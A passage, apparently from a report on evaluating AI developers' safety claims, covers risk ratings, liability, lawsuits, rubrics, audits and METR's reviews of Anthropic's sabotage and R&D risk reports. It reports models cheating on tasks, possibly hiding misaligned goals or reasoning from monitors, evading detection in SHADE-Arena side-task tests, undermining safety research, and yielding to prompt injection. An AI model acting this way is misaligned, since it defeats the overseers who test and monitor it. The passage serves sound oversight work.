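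A reader can infer from the August rating that Anthropic was less confident than before, and that the rating applies to catastrophic harm from the models it had by 15 July, but not a probability or how much larger "low" is than "very low". The rating also doesn't show that people inside Anthropic disagreed about it. Anthropic had Claude review the draft, and Claude wrote in its published comments that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The range of their estimates would have been more informative than the word alone.

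Other ratings in the report show that the same word can describe different situations. Anthropic also raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", but this time because it had found a real gap in its controls. Its rating for automated AI research stayed at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, finds "noticeably less conviction" behind that unchanged rating, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

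### The charge of implied confidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, has published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a broader criticism of how companies treat residual risk. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for themselves, not for MIRI as a whole. They examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated December 2023 to March 2025. None of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or set out a process for estimating probabilities.

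Collman and colleagues argue that the companies list the risks they can identify when they should estimate the total risk. The companies then treat guarding against every listed risk as enough, which assumes that any unlisted risk is small. As an example, they cite Anthropic, which promised a compelling case that it wasn't leaving out any threat that posed substantial risk, but in the same framework left out highly persuasive AI because the ability wasn't yet well enough understood. Poor understanding is a reason to give a wide range when estimating the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

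Collman and colleagues find the same confidence in the companies' wording. Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards "is appropriate for all of our current models", and they would insert "we believe". Google DeepMind wrote of models "reaching" a capability threshold, which they would change to "assessed as reaching". With the added words, the companies would acknowledge that a test can miss a dangerous ability.

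A simple calculation shows why that possibility belongs in the estimate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The tests have a 10% chance of missing it, in which case the developer adds no safeguards. If the tests find it, the safeguards have a 5% chance of failing. The chance of an uncontrolled dangerous ability is:

0.20 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 2.9%

Most of this risk comes from abilities the tests miss. Cutting the safeguards' failure rate from 5% to 1% lowers the total risk only to about 2.2%, while halving the chance of a missed ability lowers it to about 2%. A developer that considers only the abilities it has detected would overlook this and might spend its money on the less effective improvement.

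The case for verbal ratings is that such inputs are mostly guesses. A figure like 2.9% looks more precise than the judgements behind it, and people may repeat it without the assumptions. Companies under commercial pressure can also choose inputs that produce an acceptable answer. The experienced reviewers who examined DeepMind's safety case declined to publish likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been too subjective.

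Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute the companies' numbers, and consider that "to some extent, the whole point". They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk at which it would stop. A less flattering example from NASA also supports their view. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Two shuttles were lost in the programme's 135 flights, so the managers' estimate was badly wrong. But because both groups gave numbers, anyone could see that their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, a disagreement that would have stayed hidden if both had written "low".

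The criticism is partly out of date. By July 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy, and its risk reports now attempt an overall assessment that includes pathways it hasn't listed. Raising a rating because of uncertainty is also close to what Collman and colleagues asked for. It is still a serious weakness when a company doesn't state what level of risk is acceptable. Collman and colleagues also predict that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable, but this prediction rests on their belief that superintelligent AI would probably lead to disaster. Readers who reject that belief can still want the estimate.

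A developer could keep its verbal ratings and publish a probability range for each one, as the climate panel does. "Low" might mean a yearly chance of catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The range would be rough, but reviewers could debate whether the evidence supports it and tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "low".

### Who pays when a claim fails

The person who is hurt bears the loss first and may later recover money from someone else. Suppose the housing association's repair assistant mishandles a report of a gas smell, and an explosion injures a tenant and the family upstairs. Their losses, including damage to the building, come to £6 million.

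| Party | What it may pay |
|---|---|
| Tenant and family upstairs | Everything at first, and later whatever nobody else pays |
| Housing association | Compensation if it is legally responsible, and any loss above its insurance limit |
| Insurer | Up to the policy limit, say £5 million, if the policy covers AI |
| Developer | Perhaps £40,000 to the association, if their contract caps claims at a year's fees |

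The association would have to pay nearly £1 million itself. If the policy excludes AI, it would have to pay almost all of the £6 million, and the victims' compensation would depend on whether it could. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has offered American insurers clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A reviewer who reads "the customer remains responsible for safe use" in a developer's documents should therefore ask whether the customer's insurance covers that responsibility.

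The cap in the contract binds the association, which signed it, but not the family upstairs. The family can sue the developer directly, but they may have to prove carelessness, which is hard without the developer's internal records. A revised EU directive on product liability makes such claims easier for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so injured people have to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not carelessness.

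These rules affect how a developer judges residual risk. A company that expects to pay £40,000 for a £6 million accident has little financial reason to spend £100,000 on preventing it, even if society as a whole would be better off if it did. The reviewer can compare the total expected harm with the share the developer would pay. If the gap is large, the developer's view of what risk is acceptable deserves less weight.

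### Legal action over safety claims

Public authorities can act even when no injured person sues. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, describes the suits as consumer-protection cases over allegedly misleading statements about how safe OpenAI's chatbot is for users, including children. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

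*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. "Industry-leading" only compares its protections with those of existing products, and could be true even if every company's protections were inadequate, so it doesn't settle whether the residual risk to a child is acceptable.

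The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI labs. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed an accord at the White House promising to regulate themselves. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi's source. The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The investigation does not establish that either company broke the law.

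*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains two legal tests the FTC can use. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, and a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Brinsa, a consultant, suggests that "sandboxed" or "isolated" could become testable claims when used in a sales presentation. Broad talk about safety is harder to pursue, as the FTC's defence of puffery in the oil companies' case indicates.

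A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. For the chatbot with 50 million users, the avoidance condition favours the high-risk group, because someone in the middle of a delusion can hardly compare products and choose another. But the comparison with benefits favours the company, because it includes the convenience to the other 47.5 million users.

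The FTC also plans to request information from METR, which has investigated incidents at AI companies. Outside reviews may therefore become evidence in a case. That gives developers a reason to support their claims properly, but may also make them less willing to show reviewers anything embarrassing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

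The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The chatbot that seriously harms 50 users a year falls outside this definition, as would one that harmed 5,000 in separate incidents. The states' ordinary consumer-protection laws matter more for those people.

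Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation. Gallagher considers this a weak deterrent for OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion. The law's ban on false statements may also favour vague ratings, because an attorney general could test "below 1 in 10,000 a year" against the developer's internal estimates but would find it much harder to prove that "low" was false. If regulators want numbers, they will probably have to require them.

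### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company may be unable to pay even someone with a strong claim against it. Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends, partners and fictional characters, was once valued at more than $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, Character.AI reported that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

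In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the proceedings are generally paid before people with injury claims. In a hypothetical case where $10 million was left after those payments and the remaining claims came to $100 million, each claimant would get ten cents on the dollar, plus anything the company's insurance paid. If a developer is financially weak, the people harmed when a safety claim fails can therefore be left to bear much of the loss themselves.

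The sale may also create a new risk for users. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Character.AI says that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults who confided in its chatbots will have to rely on the next owner's promises about what happens to those conversations.

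## What reviewers can check from public documents alone

Most people who rely on a developer's promises can see only its published documents. A reviewer can use these to judge how precise a claim is and whether the published evidence supports it, but has to trust that the tests went as the developer describes.

Several people have turned this kind of reading into a score. The score measures the quality of the document, so a dangerous system can have a document that scores well. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents and praised Meta's report on its Muse Spark model for separating the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. Meta judged that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology probably put it in a high-risk category before safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable. This shows readers how much depends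 on the safeguards. A harmless spelling checker would deserve a much lower score if its maker published only half a page of vague reassurance.

### Samadi's rubric

Two weeks later, Samadi, an independent writer, proposed a scoring method. With the rubric in Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (2026), a reviewer picks a claim and rates the document's support for it from 0 to 4 in eight categories. A 0 means that the document has nothing on the category beyond rhetoric, or contradicts itself. A 2 means partial information with important gaps, and a 4 means that the claim is explicit, backed by evidence, and open to challenge and updating. The weights add up to 100:

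score = sum of (weight × rating / 4)

Samadi's worked example is a passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for each major deployment, though it may redact or summarise some of this to protect safety or its intellectual property. One category below refers to elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability during a test.

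| Category | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and scope of the claim | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Threat model and path to harm | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Capability evidence and elicitation | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Threshold and decision rule | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Safeguards and residual risk | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Governance and challenge | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Transparency, redaction and uncertainty | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Monitoring, incidents and revision | 12 | 2 | 6 |
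| Total | 100 | | 61 |

The passage lost a point on scope because OpenAI partly decides for itself which deployments are "major". It lost two points on safeguards because OpenAI promises to describe its safeguards for its more dangerous models but doesn't explain how the public could judge whether they are adequate.

The score of 61 out of 100 applies to a promise to disclose. It doesn't measure how safe OpenAI's models are or whether OpenAI has kept the promise. Samadi reports confidence in the evidence separately, as high, medium or low. If the two were combined into a single number, clear writing could make up for missing evidence. This passage gets "medium", which means that outsiders can inspect the methods, but key evidence remains inside the company or has had only partial outside testing.

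The weights are a judgement, and Samadi calls them "intentionally approximate". Safeguards and residual risk count most because, in Samadi's view, many public safety claims fail there. In this example, the weights affect the score far less than the ratings do. Every rating is a 2 or a 3, so any set of weights would give a score between 50 and 75, and equal weights would give 62.5. A reviewer who rated every category one point lower would get 36, and one who rated every category a point higher would get 86.

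Samadi reports no test of whether different raters would agree. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI evaluation, proposes minimum levels of agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The proposed minimum is 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide a deployment or go into a compliance report. The correction for chance can be large. Suppose two raters each mark 20% of claims as verifiable and agree on 80% of all claims. If they marked claims at random at that rate, they would still agree on 68%:

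chance agreement = 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68

corrected agreement = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

An agreement rate of 80% sounds respectable, but here it is only about half the proposed minimum.

### Two audits of published claims

Samadi scored one passage, while two researchers presented audits of many claims at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury asked whether outsiders could validate developers' claims using only the information released with those claims. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated how well developers and evaluators supported their claims, using model cards on Hugging Face and reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests.

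| | Chaudhury | Mahule |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 61 | 412 |
| Sources | 16 public documents from 12 developers | 68 model cards and 24 HELM reports |
| Subjects | Performance, safety and reliability | Safety, evaluation and alignment |
| Method | Six-field rubric for reproducibility | Three-point scale aligned with OECD policy |
| Main result | 21% directly verifiable | 26.3% of safety claims well supported, 28.1% unsubstantiated |

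Chaudhury found three main obstacles: ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. A developer could fix the first two by writing more carefully, but may have to release software or data to fix the third.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and it is small. The 21% is about 13 of the 61 claims. Even if the 61 were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. The audit also covers only about four claims per document, although a system card can run to more than 100 pages, so the result depends heavily on which claims Chaudhury picked.

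Across all 412 claims, Mahule rated 38.1% as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worse than the rest on both measures. The remaining 45.6% of safety claims fell in the middle of the scale, so a safety claim that wasn't well supported wasn't necessarily baseless. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims, which is about as wide as it would be if all 412 claims were independent. But claims in the same model card usually reflect the same author's habits, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

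The 26.3% for Hugging Face and the 21% for the leading developers measure different things, so they don't show that safety claims on Hugging Face are slightly better. If a developer cites a thorough study by an outside laboratory that used secret questions, the claim may be well supported even though no reader can rerun the test. Anyone can check a score on a public benchmark, but it may be poor support for calling the model safe. The audits also covered different documents, and Chaudhury's figure mixes safety claims with performance claims. Neither audit measured how many claims were false.

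### Test results without a threshold

Before these audits, developers had already been criticized for not explaining their conclusions. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) criticized the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic described tests for dangerous abilities. The models often did well on these tests, and the companies usually didn't explain why the results indicated safety.

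OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model did so well on one of four biology tests that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit, and the model matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain what result would have shown that the model could already give novices that help. Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic gave "thresholds" for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

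Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models because they tested them badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks in Anthropic's tests, while the previous version had scored 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable but didn't explain why. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

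Sometimes the number of attempts makes most of the difference. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Someone who can try repeatedly and keep the best answer has the use of the higher figure.

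One commenter defended the high thresholds, arguing that the tests didn't require long memory or learning on the job, so a model could score very well on them and still be of little use in a real laboratory. That may well be right, but the companies should have made the argument themselves. Stein-Perlman doubted that better reports would change many of the companies' decisions.

These criticisms concern models now several generations old, and the companies have since switched to basing their safety arguments about biology on safeguards. A reviewer can still ask of any new report, as Stein-Perlman did, what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

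### What STREAM asks for

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues turned that question and others into a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its 28 criteria cover benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, and the team refined them with feedback from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum, and nothing otherwise.

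The criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, the results, the human or other comparison, and the interpretation. To get full credit on one criterion, a developer has to state which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score would be only minor evidence of the ability, and more tests would be needed.

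The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues requires all the information to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. They warn that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria compared, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have overturned the conclusion. Reporting on individual tests was less complete than these totals suggest. Gemini's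 report at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria on its best-reported test, and Claude's met 11 of 23.

Missing details can change how a result looks. Reed and colleagues supplied the human comparison that Google DeepMind had left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, though on one test the experts had faced a harder version. OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, no better than its predecessor, o1, but it had used a format with a single correct choice. When the test's creators required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden the improvement.

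Two analysts scored most tests separately, then all three authors settled the differences and invited the companies to object. The authors still expect reasonable people to disagree with some of the scores. The three company reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't ignoring a standard they knew about. These reports were also among the most detailed of the time, and many other companies probably published less.

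*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators describe themselves as well as the model, because most of the evaluation reports it examined omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a guide to reports on models that a company uses internally. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for collecting published results. The format leaves open whether a score is good enough for safety, since that depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

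### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card

A reviewer can also compare a document with earlier ones from the same developer and with ones from competitors. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS didn't test the models. Outsiders couldn't have rerun the card's tests at the time, because Anthropic had temporarily withdrawn both models worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

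Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. CAISS found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credits Anthropic with better comparisons between models and more information about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material in training. But it criticises Anthropic for dropping some details about contamination that earlier cards included.

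CAISS mainly objects that Anthropic placed worse safety results under a reassuring headline. In a UK AISI test described in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. That increase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would matter much less than one from 10% to 70%. The safeguards had also become less effective against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model handled self-harm risk less well. CAISS found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

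On self-harm, the charge is only partly fair. In the card's summary, Anthropic wrote that the models perform "similarly to our previous models" in areas that include user wellbeing, but two sentences later it acknowledged "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic said that it had largely dealt with the problem by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions that its own app gives the model. A company that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume that the fix protects its users.

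CAISS also objected to a background measure that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without notice to the user. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a reviewer on LessWrong welcomed the fact that the measure took effect in only 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations, but complained that Anthropic had buried the disclosure in the card. The reviewer expected many more users than those affected to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd.

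### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies rather than documents. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, FLI staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until 3 June. They used published documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

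Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about. They included Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Robert Trager of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. FLI set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. It averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight. A score of 4.0 corresponds to an A.

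| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The industry was weakest in the existential safety domain, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development.

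Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C since the previous edition, but its score was only 0.02 below the boundary. If five experts had graded each domain, two of them could have closed that gap by each raising OpenAI's grade in one domain by 0.3 points. The difference between OpenAI and Mistral is much too large to be explained by such small changes in grading. FLI keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how closely they agreed.

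Some indicators also measure cooperation or opinion. Companies can get credit for answering FLI's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who disagrees with that call may think a company deserves no credit for endorsing it.

### Gaming, disclosure and secrecy

Companies can use any published rubric as a guide to what to write. A developer could add a heading for each of Samadi's eight categories and put nothing useful underneath. To address this, Samadi scores the connections, so that a threshold earns credit only if a decision depends on it. McCaslin and colleagues removed vague questions, such as whether a report describes how testers developed a test, and replaced them with questions about the test writers' experience in the field.

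Specific questions make empty answers harder to write, but a good answer doesn't guarantee sound practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores whether companies have made certain commitments, and acknowledges that a company could score well even if its threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model or its auditors aren't independent. It publishes the quotations and reasons behind every score, so others can at least challenge scores that seem too generous. Reviewers could also wait until a company's document is published to choose which claims to score, so that the company couldn't polish only those claims.

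FLI's grades give some support to the objection that rubrics reward disclosure over safety. Each of the top three companies got its best grade in information sharing. The top four would stay in the same order without that domain, but disclosure may still have affected their ranking, because the experts had to rely on disclosures in the other domains too. FLI admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about its practices. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. Even governments would find these reports hard to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data.

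Reviewers still have good reason to reward disclosure, because if they only penalised bad news, the safest course for a company would be to publish nothing. CAISS could criticise the self-harm results because Anthropic had published them. Samadi's rubric reduces the advantage of publishing nothing by giving little or no credit for unreported work. The remedy for misplaced trust is to separate the disclosure score from any verdict on safety, which is harder when a company gets a single letter grade.

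Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a full account of a biological test could help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests three levels of disclosure in its *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests. Companies would publish their main findings and the limitations of a study, share full threat models and detailed methods only within trusted networks, and keep specific weaknesses of a model private. A company that followed this advice could lose marks under a rubric that awards them for publishing detailed methods.

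Samadi gives partial credit for a redaction if the company explains what it withheld and why, and if readers can still follow the argument. Under STREAM, a company loses no credit for withholding sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. A statement such as "An independent expert reviewed our methods" is of little use to readers unless they know who the expert was, what the company let the expert see, and who paid for the review.

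## What reviewers with inside access can check

When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, it tells readers what Anthropic let it see and what Anthropic could remove from the review. METR did this five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and its access varied widely.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
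| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, one formal staff interview | Publication review, to protect confidential information | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted draft, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | Some detail in one minor point |
| May 2026 | Automated research by models up to Opus 4.6 | A non-public supplement, including the questions of a staff survey | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
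| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | The internal version of the August report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Automated research, and how far AI speeds it up | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### The assurance checklist

In 2025 Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts, sample data from alignment tests and a parallel review by one of Anthropic's own teams. It also listed the assumptions its verdict would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one.

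One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing down misaligned reasoning. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If they penalise suspicious reasoning in training, the model may learn to leave it out and still take the suspicious action.

Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No outside reader could have caught this, because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records, and Anthropic found it only because METR asked.

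METR also wanted to test whether the answers were honest by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had done only one such interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak reassurance, because if one relevant employee in five knew of a discrepancy, a single interview would miss it 80% of the time, while ten would miss it about 11% of the time. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

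METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Its main doubt was that Opus 4 might do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appears in writing. A draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The review improved the report, but readers of the final version could no longer see everything that had been wrong with the draft. In March and May 2026, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised reports and recommended that readers use the first.

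### Objections that private answers resolved

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerned Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR's software and its checks for cheating differed between the two models.

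Some of the private answers eased one of METR's concerns but raised another. Anthropic had reported strong results for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about the model's stealth and slightly more concerned that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

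In several places, METR dropped an objection after a private answer and marked it "resolved by private correspondence". For example, Anthropic had written that it had no confidence in one test because the test hadn't drawn out the model's full ability. METR wanted the score as well, and Anthropic confirmed privately that it was low. The label is useful because it shows which points needed more evidence than Anthropic had published, but readers still have to trust that METR was right to be satisfied.

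Access also led METR to recommend that Anthropic monitor nearly 100% of the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, instead of the 10% it was monitoring. If the 10% were a random sample and the monitor never missed anything, misbehaviour would have to occur in about 22 sessions for Anthropic to have a 90% chance of seeing even one of them.

Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of its own report. METR judged the redactions by how much they covered, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found them reasonable on the whole and said the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions, but it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

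Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. A veto is more worrying than a redaction because readers can't tell how many reviews were vetoed. Anthropic did let METR say publicly throughout the work that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never come out. METR described the process as a pilot and wanted companies in future reviews to be able to redact material but not veto publication.

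### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also considered whether a model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. It rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

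In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* set out several problems with the survey. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have picked it. Sixteen such answers could therefore support a claim that the staff thought the event less likely than not, which is much weaker than a claim that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

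The answers also changed after the survey. Three people had first said such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

That explanation is plausible, but following up only the worrying answers can bias the result even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose that 30% of people would change their answer if someone asked them again:

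| Who gets a second question | Worrying answers at first | Switch to reassuring | Switch to worrying | Worrying answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Only the five | 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

These are averages, so they can include fractions. The second procedure can only lower the count. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

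One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error and removed the objection from its updated review.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title referred to "ASL 4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and according to its introduction, the answers would help rule that level out or in. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that even careful respondents could answer well, because its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

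A member of the public could have found some of this. The system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that five people had changed their answers, and METR had criticised the survey in March. But METR learned about the title, the wording of the table and the missing answer only from its correspondence with Anthropic.

### A true conclusion from a failed argument

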